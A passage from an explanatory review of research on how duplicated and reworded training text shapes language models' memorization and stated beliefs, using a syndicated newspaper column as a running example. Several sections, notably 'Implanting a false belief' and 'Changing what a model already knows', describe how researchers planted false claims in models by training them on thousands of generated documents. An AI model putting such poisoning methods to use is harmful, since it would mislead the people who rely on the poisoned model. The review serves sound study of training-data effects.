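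But this saturation applies to words the model can predict from the column itself. Where the context doesn't reveal which document is coming, the 400 opponents keep lowering the probability of "yes", so 1 − p stays large and each new copy of the column still raises that probability. Further copies might therefore stop adding to memorization but still affect the model's answer to a neutral question.

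A model too small to store all 601 distinct texts minimises its loss by storing the ones that reduce it most. Learning the column's exact wording lowers the loss on 400 documents, while learning the wording of one opponent's article lowers it on only one. This favours the column's wording but not necessarily its position, because the opponents' articles share a conclusion and probably several arguments, and learning what they share also lowers the loss on 400 documents.

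Izzo measured how closely the predictions of Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, match the next-token counts in The Pile, their training corpus. Because most long strings in a corpus occur only once, Izzo drew a sample balanced by string length and number of occurrences. The predictions matched the counts almost perfectly for 20% of the sample. The closest matches were mostly templates and code that always continue the same way. They had a median of about 22,000 occurrences, compared with two for the worst matches. For rare strings, the models spread their predictions over many plausible continuations instead of concentrating them on the one or two that appeared in the corpus.

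More surprisingly, some strings with over 10,000 occurrences also had poor matches, especially when many different continuations were possible. In the examples Izzo lists, the uncertainty was equivalent to choosing among roughly 50 to 400 equally likely tokens. A choice between "yes" and "no" is far simpler, so this failure may not affect the free-bus question much. But a column with 400 copies lies between the very frequent strings that models usually match well and the rare ones that they don't, and the study gives no direct estimate for a contested question. Experiments that train models on contradictory claims are a better test, and Krestnikov's show that the structure of the false answers can make a model's predictions diverge from the counts in its training data.

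### Translations and rewordings as copies

The derivation treats two documents as copies only if they are identical. If an editor or a language model rewords a column for each site, each version has n_i = 1. Whether training on these versions has the same effect as training on identical copies depends on what the model learns from them.

Kazdan and colleagues found that a text and its translation affect capable models in similar ways. They compared the gradients of the two texts, using the similarity between the gradients of unrelated English documents as a baseline. In weak models, some translations into French, German or Chinese were no closer to their originals than an unrelated English text was. Larger models learned to distinguish translations from unrelated texts in fewer training steps.

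Apart from translation, their alterations were crude, such as swapping 5% of the characters, deleting 5% of the words or capitalising every other letter. They did not test an editor's paraphrase. A paraphrase keeps the meaning, the language and usually some of the vocabulary, so it probably resembles its original at least as closely as a translation does, but this is an inference from their results.

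To describe how much variety such a corpus contains, Kazdan and colleagues use the effective number of distinct meanings,

K_eff = 1 / Σ w²,

where w is the share of documents that express each meaning, and the sum runs over all meanings. In the free-bus corpus the column has w = 0.4 and each of the other 600 documents has w = 0.001, if each of those authors makes a distinct point. The sum is 0.16 + 0.0006 = 0.1606, so K_eff is about 6.2. By this measure, the corpus of 1,000 documents has as little variety as one in which about six meanings were equally common. With one copy of the column, K_eff would be 601.

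How much this matters depends on the model. Let a be the average alignment between the gradients of two differently worded texts with the same meaning, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Kazdan and colleagues estimate that n documents then provide as much independent training signal as

n_eff = n / [1 + a(n − 1)/K_eff]

documents would. This has the same form as the formula for correlated witnesses, with a/K_eff in place of ρ. Suppose the 400 sites had each published their own rewording of the column, and a model trained on 1,000 documents drawn at random from the corpus. With a = 0.01, as a weak model might have, they would be worth about 380 independent documents. With a = 0.5 they would be worth only about 12.

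The column can have a large influence even when n_eff is low. The measure falls because 40% of the documents push the model in nearly the same direction. A low value means that the extra versions teach the model little about anything else.

Rewording a syndicated column could defeat deduplication without reducing the column's influence. Metales and colleagues tested whether a MinHash detector could match altered versions of 200 news articles to their originals. It matched 92% of the versions from which they had removed the agency credit, the first line and the last 30%, but none of the versions that three language models had reworded. Four hundred rewordings of the free-bus column would therefore probably all survive MinHash, and a capable model might learn their shared argument about as strongly as from 400 exact copies. It might even learn the argument better, because no single wording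 would be frequent enough to memorize.

Kazdan and colleagues did not test that last step, which is a prediction about stance. They measured gradients and loss but did not ask their models for opinions. They also trained on exact repeats instead of rewordings, because they couldn't afford to train models large enough to recognise shared meaning. In models of 34 million to 344 million parameters, they found that drawing documents repeatedly from a limited pool raised the loss more for the larger models. This supports the claim that redundancy harms large models more, but it doesn't establish that a reworded column changes what a model answers.

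Near-matches in meaning also become more common as a corpus grows. Kazdan and colleagues compared embeddings of about 190 million educational web pages. The similarity between each page and its nearest neighbour followed a steady trend in smaller samples, then rose much faster in samples of more than about 10 million. In a corpus written entirely by language models, the faster rise began at about a tenth of that size. If websites increasingly use models to rewrite syndicated articles, exact copies may become rarer while paraphrases become more common.

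However, a developer can't tell from similar gradients whether two texts have a common origin. The figure of 6.2 is based on the assumption that the 400 opponents of free buses express 400 different meanings. If a very capable model grouped all the documents on each side together, the shares would be 0.6 and 0.4, and K_eff would fall to 1.9. By that measure, a text by an opponent who reached the same conclusion independently is as redundant as a website's paraphrase of someone else's column. A developer who reduced the weight of every text with a familiar meaning would therefore reduce the weight of 400 separate people's views along with that of the columnist's 400 versions.

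## Training experiments on copying: how repetition drives memorization

In theory, pretraining should make a model favour the wording of repeated text. Researchers have mostly tested this by checking whether models recite their training data, which is much easier to measure than opinion. Early experiments, from 2021 to 2023, mainly used models with at most 12 billion parameters, small by today's standards. More recent experiments, which insert a known number of copies of a passage into the training data, have confirmed their main finding that models memorize repeated passages far more often than unique ones.

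### Training with and without duplicates

Lee and colleagues trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on three versions of C4: the original, a version without near-duplicate pages, and a version without repeated passages of 50 or more tokens. Each model then generated 100,000 texts without a prompt. The table shows the share of the output that was copied exactly from the training data in runs of at least 50 tokens.

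| Training corpus | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.93% | 1.57% |
| Without near-duplicate pages | 0.19% | 0.26% |
| Without repeated passages | 0.14% | 0.17% |

After one pass through the corpus, deduplication had cut copying by a factor of 10 to 14. The gap narrowed after the second pass, partly because the models trained on deduplicated text copied more, which is unsurprising because a second pass amounts to a second copy of everything. The model trained on the original corpus also copied less after the second pass, for reasons that are less clear.

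Lee and colleagues also prompted the models with the first 32 tokens of pages from C4. When the page had duplicates, the model trained on the original corpus continued it almost word for word more than 40% of the time. The other two models did this less often, but they also reproduced duplicated pages more often than unique ones, which suggests that deduplication had missed some copies.

Kandpal and colleagues generated text from models of 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters and counted how often 100-character passages from the training data appeared in it. On average, a passage with ten copies in the training data appeared about 1,000 times as often as a passage with one. If the models had reproduced passages in proportion to their number of copies, it would have appeared only ten times as often.

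The models recited all passages, even repeated ones, less often than their share of the corpus would predict, but the shortfall was much greater for unique passages, which almost never appeared. Suppose a corpus contains ten copies of one column and one copy each of ten others. The repeated column takes up as much of the corpus as the other ten together, but by this estimate the model would recite it about 100 times as often as all of them combined. The other ten could still influence what the model writes in its own words, which a count of recited passages would miss.

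Kandpal and colleagues also compared two of the models that Lee and colleagues had trained. In a million samples, the model trained on the original C4 reproduced 1.4 million distinct 400-character passages from its training data. The model trained without repeated passages reproduced 68,000, about 21 times fewer.

### Why the most repeated passages survive deduplication

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) prompted models with text from their training data and counted a passage as memorized if the model produced exactly the next 50 tokens. They mainly tested GPT-Neo, a family of models trained on The Pile, using about 500,000 passages with between 2 and 900 copies each. Each doubling of the number of copies raised the share of passages that a model memorized by about the same amount. With 150-token prompts, the model with 2.7 billion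 parameters memorized 54% of the passages that had 100 copies.

Models also recited more passages when they were larger or given longer prompts. A model ten times larger memorized an additional 19% of the passages. The largest GPT-Neo model, with 6 billion parameters, could complete 33% of passages from a 50-token prompt and 65% from a 450-token prompt. A user who doesn't have a long extract from the curfew column may therefore never discover that a model can recite it.

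Some passages are so predictable that a model can complete them without having trained on them. To check for this, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which had trained on a different corpus. GPT-2 correctly completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, so most of GPT-Neo's correct completions came from memorization.

They then tested the models that Lee and colleagues had trained on C4. Of the passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original corpus, the model trained on that corpus memorized 3.6%, while the model trained on the deduplicated version memorized 1.2%. The benefit of deduplication disappeared for passages with more than about 100 copies. Even models trained on deduplicated text were more likely to memorize passages that had occurred at least 408 times in the original corpus than less repeated ones.

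Carlini and colleagues suggest that this is because deduplication is imperfect. A passage with hundreds of identical copies often comes from a template or a widely reprinted text, which probably also has many versions that differ by a few words. Software that deletes the identical copies can leave those versions in the corpus. Some of the effect could also come from passages that are easy to predict. In another family of models, Carlini and colleagues found that passages with about 140 copies were memorized more often than those with slightly more, because many of the passages in the first group were mostly blank space.

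The near-copy explanation works only if a model can learn a passage from altered versions of it. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, found that it can. They wrote 100 artificial passages of 100 tokens, inserted ten versions of each into a book, and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model further on the books. They tested whether the model's loss distinguished the original passages from similar ones it had never trained on. The score is the probability that the test ranks a random training passage above a new one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

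| Versions of the passage in the book | Score |
|---|---|
| One copy | 0.59 |
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 |
| Ten versions, 4 tokens changed in each copy of the original | 0.87 |
| Ten versions, 32 tokens changed in each copy of the original | 0.68 |

Copies with four of every hundred tokens changed produced about nine-tenths of the gain from exact repetition. If the changes are evenly spaced, no altered copy shares 50 consecutive tokens with the original, so exact-substring matching at that length would miss every one. MinHash also misses many reprints with edits this light.

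Shilov and colleagues trained an already pretrained model on their passages, so the exact scores may not apply to pretraining itself. But near-copies are common in pretraining data. In The Pile, almost 30% of the repeated passages they examined also had at least one version with no more than four tokens changed, and 10% of the passages had as many of these near-copies as exact copies. Studies that count only exact copies, including those by Kandpal, Carlini and their colleagues, therefore understate how often models were trained on some passages.

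### The Pythia pairs

Deduplication had a much smaller effect in the Pythia models, which come in eight sizes, each trained once on The Pile and once on a deduplicated version. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) prompted the models with the first 32 tokens of their training sequences and checked whether they produced the next 32 exactly. The 12-billion-parameter model trained on the original corpus had memorized 1.62% of the sequences. The models trained on deduplicated text memorized only slightly less.

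Biderman and colleagues suggest that this is because the deduplicated models went through their corpus about one and a half times. According to *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024), deduplication reduced The Pile from 300 billion tokens to 207 billion, and the models then trained for another half-pass over the same documents. That half-pass partly restored the repetition that deduplication had removed from sources The Pile's makers had included more than once.

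The Pythia result is therefore weak evidence that deduplication doesn't work. A developer who deletes copies and then repeats the remaining text may barely change how often the model trains on a passage. The two steps don't cancel out for opinions, though, because repeating the whole corpus gives every document the same number of extra copies, so a syndicated column doesn't regain its advantage over columns that only one newspaper published.

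### Inserting a known number of copies

Passages that occur often on the web may also be shorter, simpler or more formulaic than rare ones, and any of these differences could make them easier to memorize. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Hubble* by choosing at random how many copies of each passage to insert. They trained models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens from DCLM-Baseline, with 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 copies of book passages, biographies, test questions and other texts. They also removed 7,540 documents that matched the inserted texts, so that the counts would be accurate.

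The inserted text made up less than 0.1% of each corpus. The scores below show how well a test based on the model's loss distinguished inserted texts from those left out, for the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. As before, a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Copies inserted | Passages from little-read books | Biographies | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
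| 4 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

One copy left almost no trace, while 64 copies made the inserted texts almost perfectly recognisable. Because the number of copies was random, this is strong evidence that repetition itself causes memorization. Repetition can make a text more predictable to a model without enabling the model to recite it. In an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus, loss on Wikipedia passages changed measurably at four copies, but a difference in exact recitation appeared only at 16.

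The same number of copies had less effect in the larger corpus. Wei and colleagues conclude that memorization depends on how frequent a text is relative to the rest of the training data. If that were the only factor, 200 reprints of the curfew column in a corpus of 15 trillion tokens would be equivalent to about seven in their corpus of 500 billion. With seven copies, the 8-billion-parameter model could barely recognize a book passage, let alone recite it. However, larger models memorize text with fewer copies, and repeated crawling could add more copies of the 200 reprints. The experiment therefore can't show whether a much larger model would memorize the column.

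Timing also affected memorization. When Wei and colleagues inserted the texts only during the first quarter of training, the final 1-billion-parameter model had forgotten them. When they used only the last quarter, the model memorized more than when the copies were spread throughout training. Biderman and colleagues, however, cite an earlier finding that position in the training data made no difference to what the Pythia models memorized. The results may differ because Wei and colleagues put every copy in one part of training, whereas the copies in Pythia's training data, The Pile, were scattered. Timing probably matters little for a syndicated column whose copies are spread at random through a corpus, but it could matter if a developer saves selected documents for the end of training.

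### How repetition can damage a whole model

Heavy repetition can also make a model worse at predicting text it was not trained on. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained models on 100 billion tokens. Usually, 90% of the tokens came from text that occurred once and 10% from a small set of repeated text. When the repeated set was 0.1% the size of the training data and occurred 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters performed about as well as one with 400 million.

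They explain this with a rough calculation. The 800-million-parameter model normally has an average loss of about 2.0 per token, and a model half its size has about 2.2. Text that a model has memorized perfectly has a loss of 0. If the larger model uses half its capacity to memorize the repeated text, its average loss is

0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98,

which is slightly below 2.0. Training therefore favours memorizing the repeated text, even though this makes the model worse at everything else. The damage is greatest at intermediate levels of repetition. If the repeated set is very large, the model trains on each passage too few times to memorize it. If the set is tiny, memorizing it takes little capacity.

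The more recent *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* found the same pattern in models of 34 million to 344 million parameters, also with 10% repeated text. The most damaging number of repeats fell from about 1,400 for the smallest model to about 155 for the largest. At its worst, repetition made the largest model perform as if it had trained with a third less computing power. The trend implies that the most damaging number of repeats would be lower still for larger models, but the paper cautions against using it to make exact predictions about very large ones.

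Repeating training data made Hernandez and colleagues' models better at reciting particular passages, but it especially harmed their ability to copy text from a prompt, a general skill that works on any passage. The researchers put a paragraph from a *Harry Potter* book in the prompt several times in a row and measured how well the models predicted the next repetition. With 3% repeated training data, models performed on this task like models up to three times smaller, while their general performance fell by the equivalent of at most 15% of their size.

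Hernandez and colleagues took models that had trained on heavily repeated text and trained them further on computer code. The models soon forgot most of the repeated text, but they still performed worse on code than models that had first trained on unique text. Post-training might similarly remove an assistant's ability to recite a passage but leave other effects of having trained on it.

Four hundred copies of a 600-word column contain about 320,000 tokens, or 0.00003% of a one-trillion-token corpus, which is far too little to cause this kind of damage. These experiments are more relevant to a developer deciding how much repetition to allow in total. They also measured only how well models predicted text, not whether the damage pushes a model's answers towards the opinions in the repeated text.

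### Reciting a text without taking its side

Lee and colleagues counted all copied text in the same way, whether it was a phone number, a common phrase or a quotation from a public figure. Their measure would give the same score to a model that repeated the curfew column as its own view and to one that quoted the column to criticise it.

*Hubble* comes closest to testing this distinction with invented conversations. Wei and colleagues inserted chats in which each username had a persona, a short description of the speaker that the chat reflected but did not state. The models memorized the chats, but when given a username and ten possible personas, they chose the correct one little more often than chance. They did better when given a persona and ten possible usernames. On that task, the best model chose correctly 34% of the time for chats with 64 copies, compared with 10% by guessing. The models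 had learned something about the speakers, but much less than their memory of the words would suggest.

Memorized answers also transferred poorly to new forms of a question. Wei and colleagues inserted items from WinoGrande, a common-sense test in which a model chooses the right word to complete a sentence. When they inserted the items as multiple-choice questions but tested them as sentences to complete, accuracy fell as the number of copies rose. Similarly, a model might recite the curfew column's conclusion but not apply it when a user asks about curfews in different words. This is only an analogy, because a common-sense test has correct answers and the column expresses an opinion.

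Recitation isn't a reliable sign of repetition either. Carlini and colleagues found that their 6-billion-parameter model had memorized some passages that were rare in the training data, usually ones that were easy to complete. In *Hubble*, a single copy of a test question was enough to raise accuracy on some tests. Conversely, some passages with thousands of copies did not count as memorized, often because the model had changed a few unimportant characters. *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen, 2024) cites a study in which counting near-matches as well as exact ones doubled measured memorization.

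Satvaty and colleagues also describe a looser kind of memorization, in which a model reproduces facts or ideas from its training data in different words. This is closer to holding an opinion, because it doesn't depend on exact wording. But a model that had learned the curfew column this way could summarise both the column's argument and the residents' replies, so its summaries wouldn't show which side it takes. To find out, a researcher would have to ask it about the curfew and compare its answers with those of a model trained on fewer copies of the column.

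## Training experiments on belief: when a repeated claim wins over its rival

A model that can recite the curfew column may still be unable to use anything in it to answer a question. Researchers have studied this gap mainly with facts, because the answers are easy to check and researchers can invent facts that no model already knows. Some of these experiments compare identical copies of a text with rewordings of it. Others train a model on contradictory claims and record which one it then favours. In this work, a model's "belief" is little more than the claim it gives as its answer or treats as more probable.

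### Whether copies become usable knowledge

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each, covering their birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained small models from scratch on the biographies alone. They then fine-tuned the models (trained them further on a narrower task) to answer questions about half of the people, and tested them on the same questions about the other half.

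Models trained on one wording of each biography could predict its text almost perfectly, but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. They did best on birth dates, which always came straight after the person's name. Adding variety to the biographies helped much more than repeating them. Without that variety, a larger model still failed almost completely after 1,350 passes.

| Biographies of each person | Correct answers |
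|---|---|
| One wording | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, facts in the same order | 41% |
| One wording, sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, sentences in varying orders | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to identify each fact from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. When the model had trained on one wording, the classifier could identify a person's employer only at the word just before the employer's name, and its accuracy earlier in the text was about 2%. The model had learned to predict the employer from all the preceding details and had not connected it with the person. When the model had trained on varied biographies, the classifier could identify almost every fact as soon as the person's name appeared. A question contains the name but not the rest of the biography, so only a model that has connected the fact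 with the person can answer it.

A model trained on a real corpus would probably learn more from a thousand copies of a column than Allen-Zhu and Li's models learned from a thousand passes over one biography, because the web also contains many questions with answers and varied text on most subjects. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into pretraining, models trained on only one wording of each biography correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half. Including varied biographies of some people also improved answers about people who had only one.

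In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tested duplicated passages under more realistic conditions. They continued pretraining partly trained versions of OLMo, an open model, on its usual data and inserted passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars. They inserted some passages ten times in identical form, 100 training steps apart, and others in ten different paraphrases. They then measured the probability the model assigned to a key phrase in a sentence copied from the passage, in a paraphrase of that sentence, and in a sentence that combined several facts.

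Identical copies produced a larger immediate gain than paraphrases in all three tests, including the ones with new wording. But the model also forgot what it had learned from copies faster, and after 2,000 steps the two methods had produced about the same improvement. The difference in forgetting was modest: in a 7-billion-parameter model that had trained on 500 billion tokens, the rate of forgetting for combined facts was 0.20 with copies and 0.15 with paraphrases. In a version that had trained on 1.5 trillion tokens, the order reversed, with rates of 0.16 for copies and 0.19 for paraphrases. Paraphrases therefore had a much smaller advantage in this experiment than with the biographies, perhaps because OLMo had already learned from varied web text how to use a fact in a new sentence.

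The spacing between copies may matter as much as their wording. Chang and colleagues argue that gains accumulate only if the model trains on a fact again before it has lost the previous gain, so it never learns a fact that recurs too rarely, however long training continues. Two hundred reprints of the curfew column spread through a corpus of 15 trillion tokens would be 75 billion tokens apart on average, or thousands of training steps, compared with 100 steps in the experiment. If such a threshold exists, a claim with many copies could influence the model more than its share of the corpus would suggest, while a rare claim would have almost no lasting effect. Independent texts that make the same claim would also shorten the interval, so the threshold would favour common opinions as well as widely copied ones.

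### Implanting a false belief

Some researchers deliberately change a finished model's beliefs by training it on large numbers of invented documents. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make Llama 3.3, an assistant with 70 billion parameters, believe 24 false claims, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each claim, another model wrote 40,000 documents that treated it as true, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. The researchers then trained Llama on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

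The models usually applied the false claim even in tasks that involved it only indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They also tended to defend it through four rounds of argument with another model. Claims that contradicted basic science were less stable. A model trained on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

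Slocum and colleagues then varied the documents while keeping their number at 40,000. On direct questions, 40,000 paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as documents of many different kinds, but the varied documents had a much greater effect on indirect tasks. In another test, they used fewer distinct documents and repeated them to keep the amount of training the same. For plausible claims, they could cut the number of distinct documents substantially without weakening the belief. For one implausible claim, replacing 40,000 distinct documents with 2,000 repeated ones reduced the rate of false answers from 80% to 50%.

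Two thousand documents in many formats are far more varied than one syndicated column, so this experiment doesn't show what copies of a single text would do. But the studies together suggest that rewording a text makes its content more usable. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) also describes varied text as crucial for a model to acquire knowledge rather than just memorize. Four hundred rewordings of the curfew column might therefore move a model's answers more than 400 identical copies, especially on related questions that the column doesn't discuss. MinHash also tends to miss such rewordings.

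### Contradictory claims in fixed proportions

The web usually contains both a claim and its denial. Krestnikov reproduced this on a small scale with 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing in the training text once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. In one corpus the errors were random. In another, the incorrect solutions to each type of problem all contained the same mistake, so they followed a consistent rule. Krestnikov trained the models from scratch, so they had no earlier knowledge of mathematics.

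Krestnikov's measure adds up the probabilities of all possible false solutions, so a model that matched frequencies would give the correct one exactly 50%. A model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59.0% when the errors were random, but only 48.8% when they followed a consistent rule. The second figure is slightly below 50% because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter text tends to be more probable. For solutions of equal length, it was 49.3%.

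Larger models, with up to 3 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. Correct solutions got about 55% to 57% against random errors, a small advantage, and about 50% against a consistent false rule, which is no advantage. The one exception was a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in a problem and left the remaining steps correct. Against that rule, correct solutions got 55.6% from the 86-million-parameter model, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this.

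An earlier version of the paper argued that models prefer truth because true statements are easier to compress, and that this preference grows as the false rule becomes more complicated. Krestnikov has since withdrawn that claim. Much of the evidence came from comparisons with a single false solution, which inflate the preference (77.6% instead of 59.0% in the main experiment). The effect of complexity disappeared when Krestnikov counted all the false solutions. In the main corpus, models smaller than 86 million parameters also showed no preference for the truth.

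Krestnikov next varied the share of solutions that followed the consistent false rule. When the share was 60%, the model preferred the false answer in 72% of pairs, and when it was 80%, in 90% of pairs. These figures show how often the false answer was more probable than the correct one, not how probable it was. With a 60% share, a model that matched frequencies perfectly would give the false answer a probability of 60% on every problem, and so would prefer it in every pair. The 72% therefore shows that the more frequent claim usually wins, but not that the model gives it a probability higher than its share of the training solutions.

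Random errors gained less from being in the majority. With four different errors for every correct solution, matching the training frequencies would give the correct solution a probability of 20%, but the model gave it 36.1%. The model couldn't predict which error would come next, so it gave the errors less total probability than their frequency implied.

Consistency is also an advantage outside mathematics. Krestnikov trained models on Wikipedia paragraphs, half of them with names replaced throughout, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". The models preferred the true paragraph in only 46% to 49% of pairs.

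If a column states that a curfew would take up 2,000 hours of police time a year, every reprint gives the same number, while the residents who dispute it might each give a different one. Krestnikov's results suggest that this consistency would give the column's number an advantage beyond its frequency. But the residents all agree that the town should have a curfew, so on that question they are as consistent as the column. The experiments therefore give no reason to expect the column's overall position to have more influence than its frequency would predict.

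### Changing what a model already knows

Krestnikov's models began with no knowledge, whereas Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, tried to replace facts that models had already learned. They chose 52 questions and paired each correct answer with a plausible false one, such as "puck" with "ball" for the rubber object that hockey players hit. They then continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models (0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters) on texts that stated one answer or the other in the style of an encyclopedia, a news report, a forum, a social media post or an academic paper.

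| Share of texts with the false answer | Share of the model's answers that were false |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90–100% | Over 55%, with a peak of about 64% |

The remaining answers were either correct or unclear, with unclear answers usually making up 25% to 35% of the total, whatever the share of false text. When half of the texts were false, false answers therefore made up a little under half of the clear ones. The models thus roughly matched the frequency of false text, perhaps slightly favouring what they knew before. Surprisingly, their answers shifted more on concrete, widely known facts than on specialised ones, so a large amount of earlier evidence did not prevent the shift.

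The models often kept the correct answer for a long stretch of training and then switched to the false one within a short period. When all of the texts were false, a shift became visible after about 1,000 of the 12,000 training steps. Part of the abruptness may come from the measurement, since the most likely answer can switch when the underlying probabilities have barely changed.

These conditions were much harsher than ordinary pretraining. The new training text contained only claims about the chosen questions, with hundreds of texts for each, whereas unrelated text would dilute the same claims in a real corpus. The models' scores on a test of common sense fell sharply. Early in training they could give coherent reasons for a false answer, such as helium having four protons, but later their explanations broke down into repetitive fragments.

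Churina and colleagues also reworded each false claim many times. They varied the claim's share of the training text, not the number of copies of one document, so their results provide little evidence about whether identical texts would have worked as well. The new beliefs only partly carried over to Russian. The models gave fewer correct answers in Russian, but often gave unclear answers instead of the false one.

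### Style and source as rivals to frequency

When two claims are equally frequent, their style can affect which one a model favours. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on biographies of 1,000 invented people. Each person had five biographies in one style and five in another, and the two sets contradicted each other on every fact. The model assigned a higher probability to the newspaper-style version than to the novel-style version in 63.9% of test statements, and than to the social media version in 60.7%. It assigned a higher probability to correctly spelled text than to misspelled text in 59.5%. Among Pythia models, the larger ones favoured newspaper style more strongly. A professionally written column might therefore have an advantage over residents' posts even if each appeared only once.

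Li and colleagues reversed this preference by changing which style agreed with the majority. For one group of people, they added biographies in a neutral style, which supported the novel-style version over the newspaper-style version by nine to one. They then tested the model on other people, who each had two conflicting biographies, one in each style. The model now favoured the novel-style facts about these people too. It had apparently learned that novel-style texts tended to agree with the rest of its training data.

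If pretraining works the same way, a source whose claims recur throughout a corpus could become more influential even on subjects it has covered only once. The experiment doesn't show that reprinting is enough, because the supporting texts were separate biographies with their own wording. Training on 200 copies of a column might affect a model the way agreement between separate sources does, or the model might just memorize the column.

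Explicit signs of credibility seem to matter less. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents to cite well-known institutions, invented ones or none, and the strength of the implanted belief didn't change. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the belief on some tests. But all of their documents supported the same claim, so the results don't show what happens when a trustworthy source contradicts a doubtful one.

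A claim that loses to its rival may remain in the model. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) trained four models on biographies of 2,000 invented people, half of whom had two biographies that gave different universities or employers. They then worked out which answer the model favoured at each of its layers, the successive stages of its calculation. Versions of GPT-2 XL trained with and without the contradictions grew more confident at the same rate until about layer 40 of 48. After that, the version trained with them became less certain as the competing answer gained probability.

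Pham and colleagues suggest that separate circuits store the two facts and that the conflict between them appears only near the end of the calculation. This fits Slocum and colleagues' finding that their model applied the false law of gravity in one task and rejected it in another. A model that opposes a curfew when answering one question may therefore have retained the arguments for it.

### Repetition in people and in prompts

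People also tend to believe what they have heard before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) describes the first demonstration, from 1977, in which students rated the truth of 60 statements in each of three sessions held two weeks apart. They gave higher ratings to the statements that recurred, whether these were true or false. The usual explanation is that a familiar statement is easier to process, and people take that ease as a sign of truth.

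*Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2023) confirmed the effect in an online experiment with 1,000 people. Participants rated a statement as more likely to be true if they had earlier rated it on another quality, such as how interesting it was, but not if they had earlier judged its truth.

Churina and colleagues compare their results to the illusory truth effect, but the causes differ. A person can believe a statement more after seeing it once before, without any reward for doing so. Pretraining rewards a model for making repeated statements more probable. The human effect is therefore not evidence that models overweight repeated claims, and a model could overweight them without anything like a sense of familiarity.

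Griffin and colleagues also tested GPT-3 by putting both the first exposure and the later ratings in its prompt, and found the same pattern as in people. They considered training the model on the statements instead, which would have been the relevant test for questions about duplicated training data, but decided that this would be more like learning facts at school than like the standard experiment.

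Later tests suggest that even the effect of repetition within a prompt depends on the model. Bouleimen and colleagues showed four models five simulated social media feeds, with one statement repeated in every feed, and then asked for ratings on a seven-point scale. Repetition raised the truth rating by about one point in Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 and by 0.1 in Llama 3.1, and had no significant effect in GPT-5-nano. In Qwen2.5 it raised ratings of importance even more than ratings of truth, so that model may rate familiar statements higher on every scale.

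A prompt can also show a model that two reports have the same source. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) describes an experiment in which models were given tables of conflicting facts. Two of the tables matched, and a table from a government source disagreed with them. The matching tables came either from two social media sources or from the same one twice. Instructions to consider credibility and repetition shifted the models back towards the government source, and the shift was larger when the matching tables came from a single source.

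Beliefs that come from a prompt are also weaker than beliefs that come from training. Slocum and colleagues got a model to use a false claim by stating it in the prompt, but the model often abandoned the claim when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) reports a similar result even for models specially trained to accept facts in their prompts. Their beliefs gave way in long arguments more easily than beliefs implanted with 10,000 training documents. So the fact that GPT-5-nano ignores repetition in a prompt is not evidence that repetition in its training data had no effect.

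### How far facts can stand in for opinions

The pretraining loss is calculated the same way for facts and opinions, so findings about how wording affects what a model can use, how quickly it forgets, and how competing statements coexist should apply at least roughly to opinions. Findings about truth are harder to apply to opinions. The correct solutions in Krestnikov's experiments had an advantage because the rules of mathematics make them predictable, and no comparable rules determine how much freedom teenagers should have at night.

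Contested opinions may be easier to shift than false facts because they are more plausible to a model before training. Slocum and colleagues found that the probability a model gave to a false claim before training was a good predictor of how firmly it believed the claim afterwards. Most models have probably trained on plausible arguments for and against curfews, so neither position would be as implausible to them as an inverse cube law of gravity. But those arguments would also compete with a repeated column about curfews. A few hundred copies of the column would add only a little to what the model has already learned about the issue, whereas a repeated biography of an invented person has no other biographies to compete with.

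Pham and colleagues tried to change a model's choice between two stored answers by altering its internal activity, and succeeded much less often when the answers concerned real people and events than when they concerned invented ones. They also cite earlier work in which models were less certain about disputed facts than about settled ones. A model's opinions may therefore be more complex and harder to change than experiments on fictional biographies suggest.

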